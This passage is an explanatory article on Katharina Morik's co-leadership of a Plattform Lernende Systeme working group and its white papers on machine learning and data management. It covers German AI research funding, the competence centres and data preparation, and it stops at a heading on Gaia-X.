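# Katharina Morik and the Plattform Lernende Systeme working group on technological enablers and data science

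## Morik's role in the platform and its working group

Katharina Morik is a German computer scientist who has worked on machine learning since the 1980s. Until September 2022, she and Volker Markl, a database researcher at TU Berlin, led the working group "Technologische Wegbereiter und Data Science" (Technological Enablers and Data Science). The group belongs to Plattform Lernende Systeme (roughly, "platform for learning systems"), a publicly funded German network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence. Its best-known products are white papers in which named members explain a technology and recommend what government, universities and companies should do about it.

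Morik took her doctorate in Hamburg in 1981. In 1985 she became internal manager of the LERNER project at TU Berlin, which built what TU Dortmund describes as the first German knowledge-acquisition system to integrate machine learning. In 1991 she moved to Dortmund and set up the university's chair for artificial intelligence. She was later speaker (academic head) of SFB 876, a Dortmund research centre for learning from data with limited memory, energy or computing time. With Stefan Wrobel she also headed ML2R, the AI competence centre in Dortmund and Bonn, one of several places where the federal government wanted to concentrate AI researchers. ML2R became the permanently funded Lamarr Institute in July 2022. Morik has since retired.

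### The platform

The federal research ministry founded the platform in 2017. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's progress report *Designing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of society* (2020), the suggestion came from an expert forum on autonomous systems and from acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering. The research minister and the president of acatech jointly chair the steering committee, which decides on strategy and topics. The chairs were Anja Karliczek and Karl-Heinz Streibich in 2020, and Dorothee Bär and Claudia Eckert by the time of Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025). The ministry appoints the other members. In 2020 eight of the committee's fourteen members came from companies, including Bosch, SAP and Infineon.

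Most of the work happens in seven working groups. Four of them, as acatech's *Lernende Systeme* sets out, deal with questions that arise wherever people use AI: the technology itself, work and human-machine interaction, security and law, and business models. The other three began with one field of application each: mobility, health care, and environments hostile to human life, such as the deep sea or a contaminated site. (The last of these now deals with robots that learn.)

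Working group members and leaders are unpaid. The law and ethics group, for example, meets about four times a year, according to *Christoph Bieber takes over as co-leader*, a notice from CAIS, a research institute whose director joined that group's leadership. The permanent staff work in the managing office at acatech, which coordinates the groups and presents their results to the public.

Plattform Lernende Systeme calls itself an "independent broker" of different perspectives in an early statement of aims, *Selbstverständnis und Ziele der Plattform*. Its independence is limited, because the same statement also aims to make Germany a leading supplier of learning systems, so the platform exists partly to promote the technology its members discuss. The ministry founded the network and picks its steering committee. Both heads of Morik's working group also ran centres that the ministry had set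 up, Morik in Dortmund and Bonn and Markl in Berlin. When such a group recommends more money for AI research, its leaders' institutions stand to gain. But the two were also among the people best placed to judge the state of the field, and the ministry probably could not have found comparable experts who had no stake in its funding.

### Learning systems, machine learning and data science

The platform's founders defined learning systems as machines, robots and software that use data to carry out abstractly described tasks without a programmer specifying each step. English versions of the platform's texts often use the term "self-learning systems" instead. In practice, both terms mean AI based on machine learning.

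*Maschinelles und Tiefes Lernen* (Kersting and Tresp, 2019), the working group's first white paper, uses the American computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of machine learning as the science of building programs that "automatically improve with experience". People still write a program, but it works out the solution from examples instead of having the solution written into it.

To detect credit-card fraud with machine learning, a programmer supplies a large number of past payments and marks which ones were fraudulent, instead of trying to write a rule for every suspicious pattern. The learning program adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until the model's answers fit those examples well. The bank then applies the model to new payments. This is supervised learning, because the examples come with the right answers. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for structure without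 such answers, and in reinforcement learning, it tries out actions and adjusts to rewards. Deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks with many layers, can be used for any of the three.

Data science is wider, and the working group's page, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 1*, describes it as the whole process of managing, curating, cleaning and analysing data, then storing, checking and applying the resulting models. In the fraud case, somebody has to merge records from several computer systems, remove duplicates, check whether the payments marked as fraud really were fraud, and notice when customers' habits have changed so much that the model no longer fits. Keim and Sattler, in *Von Daten zu KI*, the group's white paper of November 2020, also include knowledge of the field the data come from.

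Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Technologies and Data Science* gives a short history of learning from data in three stages. At first, researchers carefully compiled small data sets from which a program could derive rules that an expert could read and judge. Then came data mining, the analysis of existing databases for purposes such as direct marketing and product recommendations. In the third stage, data arrive as a stream, often from sensors in many places, and the model has to respond in real time. The combination of large data volumes and small recording devices imposes hard limits on memory, energy and computing power.

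Morik's career closely follows the stages described in the history. LERNER belongs to the first stage. Around the time of the second, she co-founded an international conference on data mining, and SFB 876 addressed the limits that came with the third. The history is unsigned and already names her successors as heads of the group, so her authorship can't be assumed.

### The working group's task and members

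The working group deals with what has to be in place before anyone can build a learning system. During Morik's time it divided this into research, education and the transfer of knowledge into use. Guided by a list of questions, its members asked which fields of AI research matter most and where German research is strong or weak. They also asked how universities could train specialists better, which skills companies need from research, and what speeds up or holds back the use of machine learning. Nearly all the questions concerned the conditions for AI in Germany rather than any particular method. By 2024 and 2025 the group had turned to specific techniques: explainable AI, AI that runs on or near the device where data are produced, large language models, and hybrid systems that combine learning from data with human knowledge.

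The group is also supposed to give impetus to all the other groups, which the platform calls a cross-cutting function. The clearest example from Morik's years is its work on certification, or how an independent body could check that an AI system meets agreed standards. The working group took this up with the group for security, law and ethics, first in a short discussion paper in 2020 and then in a joint white paper. The platform also cooperated with the German Informatics Society on the society's December 2019 working paper about what data science courses should teach.

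The group's page lists 23 members, though the platform describes the list as an excerpt. Twelve work mainly at universities and four at research institutes such as those of the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies. Seven come from companies, which range from the chip maker Infineon and the software firm SAP to a very small business. The platform draws its members from "science, business and society", but nobody on this list represents a trade union, a consumer organisation or a charity. That is perhaps unsurprising for a group on technical foundations, but it means that the group's advice on research and training comes from people who do research or hire researchers.

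### When Morik led the group

According to TU Dortmund, Morik led the working group with Markl "from the beginning until 2022". The earliest dated document is a notice of 5 February 2018, SFB 876's *Katharina Morik among the leaders of Germany's "Platform Learning Systems"* (2018), which lists her as a working group head without specifying the group. The white papers of 2019 and November 2020 identify it, listing Morik and Markl as heads of Technological Enablers and Data Science. Her leadership therefore began between the platform's launch in 2017 and early February 2018.

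The end of Morik's role is easier to date. On 22 September 2022, the Munich Center for Machine Learning announced in *Platform Lernende Systeme* that Volker Tresp was a new co-head of the group. Tresp, a professor of machine learning in Munich, knew the group well because he had co-written the 2019 white paper. The Bavarian research institute fortiss reported in *New AG dual leadership at platform Lernende Systeme* that his co-head was Ute Schmid, who works on cognitive systems at the University of Bamberg.

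fortiss explains the change of heads only in general terms, saying that after five years, and "after successful work", individual posts were changing hands in some of the groups. According to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the robotics group also got a new co-head in the same month. None of these accounts gives a reason for Morik's departure. Her university page lists her as retired ("im Ruhestand") but gives no date, so it is unclear from the page whether her retirement and her departure were connected.

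From September 2022, Morik remained in the group as one of more than twenty members, with no special responsibility for what it published. She and Markl were both still on the members' list in May 2026, but the list does not show how much either of them contributed.

### How the group credits its white papers

Heading the group did not make Morik an author of its papers. The white papers on machine learning (2019) and data management (2020) each have a credits page that separates these roles.

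| Role | White paper of 2019 | White paper of 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | Kristian Kersting (TU Darmstadt), Volker Tresp (Siemens and LMU Munich) | Daniel Keim (University of Konstanz), Kai-Uwe Sattler (TU Ilmenau) |
| Other members' part | Conversations with Morik and five others, all named | Discussion in the working group, no names |
| Heads of the group | Morik, Markl | Morik, Markl |
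| Editors from the managing office | Andreas Heindl, Johannes Melzer | Maximilian Hösl, Ursula Ohliger |

Two members write the text, others talk to them or discuss the subject in the group, and the office's staff edit it. The heads, Morik and Markl, are listed on a separate line. There is no mention of a vote, formal approval by the heads or dissent, and it is unclear how much power the two had over the wording.

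Later descriptions of who wrote the paper are less precise. Stefan Kramer of Mainz, like Morik, was one of the six people Kersting and Tresp consulted, though Morik was also head of the working group. His department announced in the University of Mainz's *Prof. Kramer participates in "Plattform lernende Systeme"* (2019) that he "was involved with the publication". The office went further in its 2020 progress report, saying that the working group had created the paper. Both statements are reasonable, but a reader who saw only these could easily mistake Morik for one of the authors.

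The credits in the 2019 paper show that Kersting and Tresp spoke with Morik before or while they wrote it. They do not link any passage to any of the six conversations, so this evidence cannot show that a particular recommendation was hers. There is less evidence for the 2020 paper. Morik probably took part in the discussion that Keim and Sattler acknowledge, since she was leading the group, but they do not name the participants. The paper's subject, data management, is also closer to Markl's work than to hers, and Keim and Sattler cite an article by Markl when they define data science. Neither paper lists a publication by Morik among its references, which also suggests that her influence was limited, though only weakly because the lists are so short.

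Morik probably found the general line of both papers acceptable, since a working group head who strongly objected to a paper would probably not have let it go out with her name in the credits. This does not show that she would have chosen the same priorities or put them in the same order.

Her own positions are easier to find in texts she signed. She published a guest article on the state of German AI research in the 2020 progress report, which the platform also issued separately as *Status quo der KI-Forschung in Deutschland*. In a video listed in the platform's *Media Center*, she and Markl answer questions about the technological challenges on behalf of the group.

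## The 2019 white paper and Morik's 2020 article on German AI research

The working group's first white paper came out in June 2019, seven months after the federal government adopted a national AI strategy and promised an extra three billion euros for AI by 2025. With that money already promised, Kersting and Tresp could write about what it should pay for instead of arguing that Germany should fund AI research. Morik's article in the platform's 2020 progress report is mostly about where the money should go and how long the funding should last.

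### What Kersting and Tresp recommended

Most of the AI successes of the time, such as machine translation and image recognition, depended on deep learning. Kersting and Tresp compared data to crude oil, which must be refined before it can power an engine, and learning methods to the refinery. Germany had strong research in many areas, but they feared it would fall behind unless it invested more in machine learning, especially deep learning. They also thought much basic research remained to be done, because the theory of deep networks still had gaps and engineers found good designs largely by trial and error.

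Kersting and Tresp name nine fields that Germany should strengthen, ranked by how much each mattered to technical progress at the time:

1. The foundations and methods of machine learning, including statistics, data cleaning and the testing of models
2. Deep learning
3. AI infrastructure, above all computing clusters
4. Research on new kinds of computing hardware
5. The building of whole systems, for instance AI that works alongside conventional methods or runs on a few milliwatts
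6. Other AI methods, such as logical reasoning, search and planning
7. Other parts of data science, such as data collection and data management
8. The application of AI and the study of its social effects, including discrimination
9. Statistics and related skills at school

Computing power thus ranks above data management and logical reasoning. The clusters would use graphics processors (GPUs) or other chips that speed up learning. Kersting and Tresp wanted AI experts and politicians to work out quickly how to design and build them, and wanted everyone with proven expertise to have access. They gave no size, budget or operator, so the recommendation is hard to check. The fourth item is more speculative. They expected future AI hardware to differ greatly from the clusters of 2019, and thought that a country which had studied the alternatives early would have an advantage when the change came.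 They added that the main difficulty lay more in getting data to the processors efficiently than in the processors themselves.

The paper's details on deep learning are dated. Kersting and Tresp mention convolutional and recurrent networks but not the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's large language models. They do mention self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled data, as language models do.

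The paper ends with seven instruments. Two are permanent professorships and access to computing clusters. Two more support contact between researchers, through links with other sciences such as statistics and medicine, and through money for graduate programmes, visits and travel. The other three are joint innovation programmes with companies, places where researchers and firms work close together, and support that gives graduates time to turn an idea into a product.

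Kersting and Tresp want permanent professorships because professors train the people who then take AI into companies and other disciplines. Start-up money that runs out after a few years does not secure such posts. They also advise against creating many posts at once, and want universities to fill them continuously and in open competition, perhaps with the help of a foundation. They don't explain why the timing matters, but there are probably two reasons. Universities that all recruit in the same year compete for the same few candidates, and the people they appoint stay for decades, which leaves the posts taken when researchers with newer specialities come along. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, soon described a "hard road" to the government's promised 100 new AI professorships in *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2020), and warned that extra professorships alone would not put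 Germany in the top league.

Researchers and companies everywhere built on free, open-source packages from US internet firms, mainly Google. Kersting and Tresp accept that this saved people from reprogramming standard methods, but they worry that outsiders cannot see which algorithms a company has released and which it has kept for itself. A German firm may build its product on the public version while its American competitor uses something better. Nobody can easily take back code already released under an open licence, so the risk lies mostly in what the company does next. Kersting and Tresp propose some autonomy in computing power, storage and tools, which they think Germany can achieve only together with other European countries.

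### Is AI "harder than you think"?

Kersting and Tresp took this phrase from a 2018 newspaper article by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis and used it for several claims, some of which have held up better than others. Their central claim is that AI always includes machine learning but never consists only of it. They expected future systems to combine machine learning with other methods.

They cite as evidence AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaGo Zero. Both combined deep learning with classical algorithms; AlphaGo Zero, for example, searched through a tree of possible moves. Their other evidence is the Allen AI Science Challenge, which its organisers described in a 2017 publication. Programs had to answer multiple-choice science questions at middle-school level. All the winning programs used machine learning, but none did as well as a competent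 pupil, and the winners argued that doing so would take deeper reasoning.

The contest no longer shows a limit of machine learning. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum*, a progress report with figures from 2022, Ute Schmid wrote that large neural networks could now solve problems that require logical inference and had seemed impossible until recently. The 2017 winners were right that such questions require reasoning. Kersting and Tresp took the result as a sign that learning needed help from other methods, but language models have since acquired much of this ability through training. Tresp more or less conceded this in a 2025 interview with the platform. He said that language models surprise even specialists, and that their skill at approximate reasoning and writing code seems to come from the size of the models and the variety of their training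 data, without anyone having trained it explicitly.

The success of language models does not settle whether learning is enough by itself. A good answer to an exam question is not guaranteed to be right, and Tresp's remaining examples all concern guarantees or speed. He said in 2025 that classical and hybrid systems still led in the split-second control of cars and aircraft, and that engineers who verify the logic of a railway signal box use logic-based AI because they have to be able to prove every statement. A language model might well write such a proof, but the engineers would still need a checker that cannot hallucinate. This is a good argument for other methods in safety-critical work, but it is much narrower than the 2019 claim.

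The group's later leaders kept to the broader version. In her article for Plattform Lernende Systeme, Schmid called combining pattern recognition with semantic methods the next challenge for AI research. Morik told TU Dortmund University in 2022 that her institute stood for "Triangular AI", which uses knowledge and context as well as data. Both statements describe research plans, so they are not evidence that the combined systems work better.

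Kersting and Tresp also meant that AI was hard to build. It took large, expensive teams and labelled examples that were often difficult to obtain. Labelling is now much less of an obstacle because, as Schmid explains, large models can learn from existing texts, images and videos without labels. Kersting and Tresp predicted that small groups of non-experts would one day apply AI to their own problems, and language models that answer in ordinary language have largely made that possible. There has been less progress on energy use. Kersting and Tresp put AlphaGo's power consumption at about a megawatt and that of small embedded devices at milliwatts, a difference of roughly a factor of a billion. In 2025 Tresp still thought generative AI was far less efficient than the human brain, which runs on less than 100 watts.

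### Morik's case for critical mass

Morik begins with Germany's position in a ranking by SCImago, which compares countries' research output. Germany came sixth for the number of AI publications, both in 2018 alone and on average from 1996 to 2018, and third for citations, behind the United States and Britain. She takes this as a sign of broad strength, especially in basic research. But the ranking covers AI as a whole, and she is concerned with machine learning. German AI researchers at first concentrated on classical problem-solving, and there were few professorships for machine learning. In a short interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme she is blunter, saying that Germany "has not supported research on Machine Learning for a very long time". She helped build up the field in the 1980s through European projects and a summer school with the University of Paris-Sud.

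Her argument for AI competence centres follows from this shortage. She writes that scientific progress requires a certain number of researchers in one place. Germany had too few machine learning professors to reach that number in many places, so it made sense to concentrate them in a few. The research ministry set up five centres, in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen, Dresden/Leipzig and Dortmund/Bonn, alongside the DFKI, which dates from 1988. It originally planned to spend about 64 million euros on the five from 2019 to 2022, or a little over three million per centre per year. The research minister, Anja Karliczek, then announced that she would double the sum.

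Describing the competition in the interview, Morik says that a single university in the United States or China has about 20 professorships for different areas of AI, each with its own postdocs and computers. She names no universities and gives no source, so the figure is best read as an experienced researcher's estimate. It also doesn't show where the critical mass lies. Eight professors can share a computing cluster and supervise doctoral students together, just as 20 can, and Morik offers no evidence on how much is lost below a given size. She still firmly concludes that AI research "as an achievement of individuals" no longer works.

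She also calls for long-term funding. She argues that German research reached a leading position early because the state kept funding DFKI and the institutes of the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, and that temporary projects would not be enough to compete with China and the United States. Her own research centre in Dortmund, SFB 876, was funded for twelve years, the longest period its funding scheme allows.

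Her third demand is that European countries coordinate this investment, starting with Germany and France. The two governments signed an AI roadmap in Toulouse in October 2019, with plans for joint research projects, secure infrastructure for storing and exchanging data, and a common approach to technical standards and legal questions. Morik coordinated the German centres' part in the cooperation, which was to include exchanges of scientists for about four weeks of "joint thinking", discussions of what AI courses should teach, and help with computing capacity. She thought Europe could distinguish itself through trustworthy AI that moved quickly from basic research into use.

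### Concentrating or spreading the money

Morik had a stake in the centres. She co-led the one in Dortmund and Bonn, coordinated the work of all five, and had initiated them, according to the Lamarr Institute's profile *Katharina Morik*. Her call to expand important research centres was therefore a call to expand her own project. Her argument may still be right, but she does not set out the case against it.

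One argument against concentration is its effect on teaching. Morik herself points out that professors train the people who use AI in companies and the teachers who pass the knowledge on. Students and companies are all over the country, and a student in Rostock gains little from a new professor in Tübingen. Concentration also leaves the choice of research topics to fewer people, which is risky in a field where methods quickly become outdated. Strong centres may also recruit good researchers away from smaller universities, so some of their gain is a loss elsewhere.

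Morik replies that the centres should "radiate" into their surroundings. They would work with other universities and companies, host visiting researchers and hold summer schools. In the long run she wants machine learning to be taught and researched at almost all universities, as classical AI already was, so she sees concentration as a step towards that goal.

Kersting and Tresp lean slightly more towards spreading resources from the start. They ask for a broader base for top-level research and for computing clusters open to all qualified users. But they also want talented people and companies to gather in the same places, and they do not say how many posts any one university should get. The two texts conflict mainly over timing. A centre reaches critical mass only if it makes many appointments within a few years, which Kersting and Tresp advise against.

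There is some evidence that the centres' influence spreads to other universities. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia pays selected researchers at other universities up to 600,000 euros over four years to join the network of the Lamarr Institute, the successor to Morik's centre. According to CASA's *Asja Fischer becomes new Lamarr Fellow*, the researchers selected in the third round were professors in Bochum and Düsseldorf. A notice from the science news service idw also lists the institute among the foundations of a new regional unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, with members from Cologne to Paderborn. But both examples are from the institute's home state, and the first depends on extra money from that state, so they provide little evidence about universities in a region without a centre.

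### What followed up to 2026

Morik got the lasting funding she had asked for. The federal and state governments agreed to make the five centres permanent if they passed a scientific review, according to the GWK, the governments' joint science conference. An international panel evaluated the centres in 2021, and permanent funding began on 1 July 2022. TU Dresden's *Eins von fünf* (2022) puts this funding at up to 100 million euros a year from the federal government and the states together. The original plan was for 16 million a year, which was then doubled to 32 million. The Berlin centre alone receives 22 million a year, according to BIFOLD (2022).

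DFKI, one of Morik's examples of what patient funding can do, is outside this arrangement. It receives up to 11 million euros a year from the research ministry as project funding, according to DFKI's *German and French AI Competence Centres Strengthen European AI Sovereignty* (2025).

Morik was founding director of the Lamarr Institute, formerly ML2R, and retired in 2023. Its partners are still TU Dortmund, the University of Bonn and two Fraunhofer institutes, and they expect to invest about 126 million euros in professorships, research teams and young researchers by 2028, according to the University of Bonn's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025).

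The professorships went a different way. The government reached its target of 100 new AI professorships by May 2022, and the total was 150 by July 2024, with 54 people appointed from abroad. A breakdown by Plattform Lernende Systeme shows that only 24 of the 150 are at the five centres. Another 85 came through a tenure-track programme, which gives early-career professors a route to a permanent post, and 18 are Humboldt professorships, a well-endowed award for researchers from abroad. So the government concentrated its institutional funding and spread most of the new posts. (The split is not quite so clean, because some Humboldt professors also work at the centres.)

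The centres are still small compared with Morik's figure of 20 professorships at one university. The one in Saxony plans up to 12 AI professorships and two Humboldt professorships, split between Dresden and Leipzig, according to its page *AI Professorships*. These are in addition to the professors already there, so the real gap is smaller. The government also went against Kersting and Tresp's advice on timing by creating the first 100 posts in little more than three years. In 2025 Tresp asked for "significantly more" professorships and better access to GPUs, and complained that many well-trained researchers left for Zurich, London or North America. Five years earlier, Morik had cited the foreign demand for German postdocs as proof of their good training.

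Cooperation with France moved slowly. Around the time ML2R changed its name, Morik and her French counterpart Isabelle Herlin organised a workshop near Versailles, which ML2R announced as a deepening of the partnership. But the French centres did not join the German centres' annual meeting until November 2025, six years after Toulouse, and the French coordinator Pierre Alliez still called it the start of a structured initiative. In June 2026 DFKI and Inria, the French national institute for computer science, agreed to set up a permanent joint centre, with the first programmes due in late 2026. DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, said in its *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that the partners were now "moving beyond mere declarations of intent". The centre's two founders were already working together before the roadmap, though it is open to other institutions.

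Outside assessments of German AI research are fairly good. The OECD wrote that the national strategy had laid the foundation for Germany "to emerge as a global leader in AI research", as quoted in *OECD Deems Germany "Global Leader" in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Germany Trade & Invest, the country's trade promotion agency. *Gutachten 2026 Kurzfassung* (2026), by the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the federal government, describes Germany's position in AI as relatively weak, less because of its research than because of its ability to turn new ideas into technology and products. According to EFI (2026), the weakness shows up more in patent applications than in publications.

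Plattform Lernende Systeme counted 6,732 German AI articles for 2021 and, in its *AI Monitoring*, 7,042 for 2025. If it used the same method both times, output grew by less than 5% in four years, despite the new professorships. Growth may still pick up, because new professors take time to build their groups, but that alone would not fix the weakness the commission found. Kersting and Tresp devoted three of their seven instruments to getting research into companies, and Morik wrote that practical use must always be a goal of AI research. However, the most specific requests in both texts were for professors and their working conditions.

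## The 2020 white paper on data management and data infrastructure

Kersting and Tresp had placed data management seventh among the nine fields that Germany should strengthen. The group's next white paper, a year later, was entirely about data management. Keim, who works on data visualisation, and Sattler, who works on databases, argue that people who discuss AI often overlook data management, even though learning systems depend on it.

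### How strong the evidence is

Keim and Sattler write that collecting and preparing data accounts for up to 80% of the effort in an AI project. They took the figure from TDWI's *AI and BI Projects Are Bogged Down With Data Preparation Tasks* (2019), a trade article by Wayne Yaddow. Yaddow took it from a newspaper interview in which Arvind Krishna, then a senior vice president at IBM, explained why some customers gave up on AI. The figure is therefore a manager's estimate, and IBM has used similar figures to market its data science products. Yaddow also cited a survey by the market research firm IDC with a much lower figure, which Keim and Sattler don't mention.

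The blog post *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* (2020) traced the claim through several surveys and found only one that came close to that figure. In 2016 CrowdFlower, which sold a service for improving data, surveyed about 80 data scientists, according to Angela Guess. Their answers add up to roughly 80% only if collecting data is included with cleaning it. A textbook chapter, *The central role of data quality*, notes that CrowdFlower did not explain who took part, and that the percentages might be shares of respondents rather than of working time. A later survey by the software company Anaconda found a lower share, according to *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds*.

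| Survey | Share of time | Tasks counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdFlower, 2016 | 79% | Collecting, cleaning and organising data |
| Kaggle, 2018 | about 26% | Gathering and cleaning data |
| IDC, 2019 | 33% | Data preparation |
| Anaconda | about 45% | Preparation, including loading and cleaning |

These surveys do not quite refute Krishna. They ask how people who work with data spend their own time, while Krishna was talking about whole projects, in which other staff may do much of the collecting. But a quarter to a half is a safer figure for the data scientists themselves, and it is still enough to make data preparation a large part of the job. (All four surveys predate language models that can write cleaning code, so the share may be quite different now.)

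Keim and Sattler's other figure comes from the platform's online map of AI applications in Germany, where 423 of the 745 applications (57%) were listed under "data management and analysis" in June 2020. This is weak evidence, because the category combines management with analysis, and practically every application of machine learning analyses data. The map is also a collection of examples, so its percentages may not hold for German AI in general. The count itself is uncertain, because the caption of a neighbouring chart gives 401 for the same category.

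Neither figure shows that anyone neglects data management. The best evidence of neglect may be the group's own 2019 ranking, although Kersting and Tresp included data cleaning in their top item. Keim and Sattler have better support for their claim that the choice of data can affect a result more than the choice of algorithm, for which they cite research from 2001 and 2009.

### From sensor data to a prediction

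Keim and Sattler describe data science as a chain of nine steps. An invented example shows what happens in each. A mid-sized company makes packaging machines, and 300 of them run in customers' factories. Sensors record vibration, temperature and motor current, and the company wants to warn customers a day before a gearbox fails.

1. **Acquisition:** The company stores the sensor readings, and its technicians log every repair. Over two years they record 60 gearbox failures.
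2. **Selection:** An engineer chooses which machines and periods the program should learn from.
3. **Cleaning:** She removes duplicates and impossible values, such as a temperature of minus 200 degrees.
4. **Integration:** She combines the readings with the repair log and marks the 24 hours before each failure as "about to fail".
5. **Exploration:** She plots the data and looks for patterns and oddities.
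6. **Analysis:** She works out which measurements differ most between the marked periods and the rest.
7. **Modelling:** A learning program fits a model that gives each machine a daily risk of failure.
8. **Visualisation:** The service department sees the risks on a screen.
9. **Interpretation:** A manager decides whether a warning justifies sending a technician.

In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Kai-Uwe Sattler*, Sattler uses predictive maintenance to explain why data acquisition matters. A company has to record faults as well as normal operation, or the program will have no examples of what it should predict.

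If the technicians log the date of the repair, usually two days after the breakdown, and the engineer takes it for the date of the failure, the 24 hours she marks fall in a period when the machine was already standing still. The model learns to treat a cold gearbox and a motor without current as signs of an imminent failure. It does very well in tests because the test data contain the same wrong dates, but in the factory it gives its warning after the machine has broken down. A more powerful learning method would only learn the wrong pattern more reliably.

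The usual measure of accuracy would not help much either, because a model that never gave a warning would be right 99.97% of the time. Daily predictions for the 300 machines add up to 219,000 over two years, and only 60 of them should be warnings.

Somebody who knows the machines could find the mistake during exploration by plotting the readings around a few failures and noticing that the motor was off. The engineer would then go back, take the time of each breakdown from the machine's controller, and repeat the later steps. Loops like this are central to Keim and Sattler's account. In a traditional data warehouse, software extracts, converts and loads data in a fixed order. A data science project needs people to check the result of each step and decide whether to change the data, the method or the settings. Keim and Sattler therefore want data scientists to understand the whole chain, because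 a step that looks fine by itself can still ruin a later one.

### Technologies for managing data

Keim and Sattler use "data engineering" as a general term for managing, integrating and preparing data. Database researchers and companies have worked on this for 30 to 40 years, and the paper sorts their methods into five groups:

- **Storage:** Indexes, compression and copies on several computers make data quicker to find and harder to lose. The same methods work for training data and finished models.
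- **Preparation:** Statistical and learning methods find errors, fill gaps and link records that describe the same thing.
- **Scaling:** Systems such as Apache Spark and Apache Flink spread the work over many computers. They can also process a stream of sensor data as it arrives.
- **Running complex processes:** Users describe the result they want, and the system works out an efficient way to produce it. This group also covers models that continue to learn from data collected while they are in use.
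- **Repeatability:** The system keeps earlier versions of the data and a record of changes.

Repeatability matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the machine maker's model misses a failure in March, and by the time the customer complains, the company has corrected hundreds of log entries and retrained the model twice. With versioned data, an engineer can retrieve the tables as they were when the company trained the March model. She finds the wrong repair dates, corrects only those, retrains the model and checks whether the warning appears. Without the old version, she could not tell whether the data, the program or the settings caused the mistake. She also needs the old model and its code, which is one reason to store them in the database too. Keim and Sattler say people increasingly do this.

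They think conventional databases are not enough. Tables are often too rigid for loosely structured data or networks of relationships. Many learning methods go through the data repeatedly, so the data have to move back and forth between the database and the analysis software. When a sensor stream never ends, a company can't wait for all the data to load before starting the analysis.

### Bias in selected data and in accurate data

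Data quality usually means that records are complete, consistent and up to date. Keim and Sattler add fairness, because a poor choice of training data can lead to discrimination. The press release for the paper, acatech's *Competencies and sovereign infrastructure* (2020), gives the example of software that assesses job applicants. If a company trains it only on people it hired in the past, and most of them were men, the software will tend to rate women lower. The training data also leaves out everyone the company rejected, including women who would have done the job well.

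Adding the rejected applicants would not necessarily solve this. If recruiters used to turn down qualified women, a program that learns to predict the recruiters' decisions from a complete and accurate record will do the same. Cleaning the data does not help, because none of the entries is wrong. Keim and Sattler acknowledge that even data of the best quality can reflect discrimination in society.

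Their fairly modest remedy is that data scientists should know about ethics, data protection and equal treatment law, and be aware that such distortions exist. Awareness helps a team notice the problem, but someone still has to decide what the software should predict instead of past hiring decisions. That decision belongs to the employer at least as much as to the data scientist.

### Education, research and use in companies

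The paper ends with five fields of action: data literacy, the training of specialists, infrastructure, research and practical application. Data literacy is the ability to collect, judge and use data sensibly. Keim and Sattler want schools and universities to teach it far beyond computer science. They adopt this demand from the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik), which had set it out with mathematicians, physicists and chemists in *Data Literacy und Data Science Education* (2018).

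Keim and Sattler want data science and computer science degrees to teach specialists more data engineering. They refer to the Gesellschaft für Informatik's curriculum paper, *Data Science* (2019), which sorts what students should learn into 14 fields, from mathematics and databases to data ethics. For each of three groups (graduates in computing or mathematics, graduates in other subjects, and people already in work), the paper sets out whether learners should be able to understand, apply or analyse a topic.

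The curriculum requires computing and mathematics graduates to learn to apply data preparation, but to reach the top level in the main machine learning methods. Graduates of other subjects who take a data science master's must reach the top level in data preparation too, probably because someone who knows the field is better at recognising a wrong value. Keim and Sattler's call for more data engineering therefore goes somewhat further than the curriculum they cite.

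Morik's working group endorsed the curriculum paper, but she was not one of its 14 authors. Ulf Brefeld, a machine learning professor in Lüneburg, represented the platform. The paper advised school leavers to start with a traditional subject and study data science at master's level, although Morik's university already offered a bachelor's degree in data science.

This part of the advice led the society and the platform to publish recommendations for master's programmes in 2021. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Master's programs in Data Science* describes them as minimum standards and a basis for accreditation, the formal approval of degree programmes. The recommendations apply to students who already have a degree in computing or mathematics, so they do little for the wider data literacy that Keim and Sattler also wanted.

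Keim and Sattler's requests on research and application are more general. They want the government's AI strategy and companies' research projects to treat data engineering and machine learning as one process. They also want companies to take more care in collecting, preparing and securely storing data, including data generated while a system is running. Industrial and medical data are often highly sensitive, so each industry needs its own arrangements.

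### Infrastructure and small data

Keim and Sattler warn against copying the models of large internet companies just because the results look impressive. To judge such a model, researchers need to understand the method and its limits, know the training data, and be able to run similarly expensive training themselves. They therefore need storage, computing power and shared collections of data. Researchers who study data management also need large systems on which they can change the underlying processes and run experiments.

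The case for this is good, but Keim and Sattler, like Kersting and Tresp before them, don't specify a size, budget or operator, or what data the shared collections should contain. (The group became more specific in 2023, when it called for an open German text data set.) In its press release, acatech called for an "independent" infrastructure, a stronger demand than the white paper's wish for "suitable" infrastructures.

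Keim and Sattler list two start-ups as successes of German database research, Munich's HyperDB and Berlin's Data Artisans, the company behind Flink. The American software company Tableau bought HyperDB in 2016, and the Chinese group Alibaba bought Data Artisans in 2019. Flink is open-source software, so German companies can still use it. But the sales suggest that independence is difficult, because funding good research does not by itself keep the resulting companies in European hands.

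Many German companies instead have too little data. Keim and Sattler mention medical technology and mechanical engineering, where smaller firms in particular often have small data sets spread over poorly connected systems. The invented machine maker has millions of sensor readings but only 60 failures, and a deep network could easily memorise those 60 without learning what they have in common. Keim and Sattler ask that infrastructure, research and training take "small data" methods into account, but recommend no particular method. The machine maker could adapt a model trained on similar machines, simulate additional failures, build in what its engineers know about gearboxes, or pool its data with other companies.

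### Gaia-X and the European data spaces

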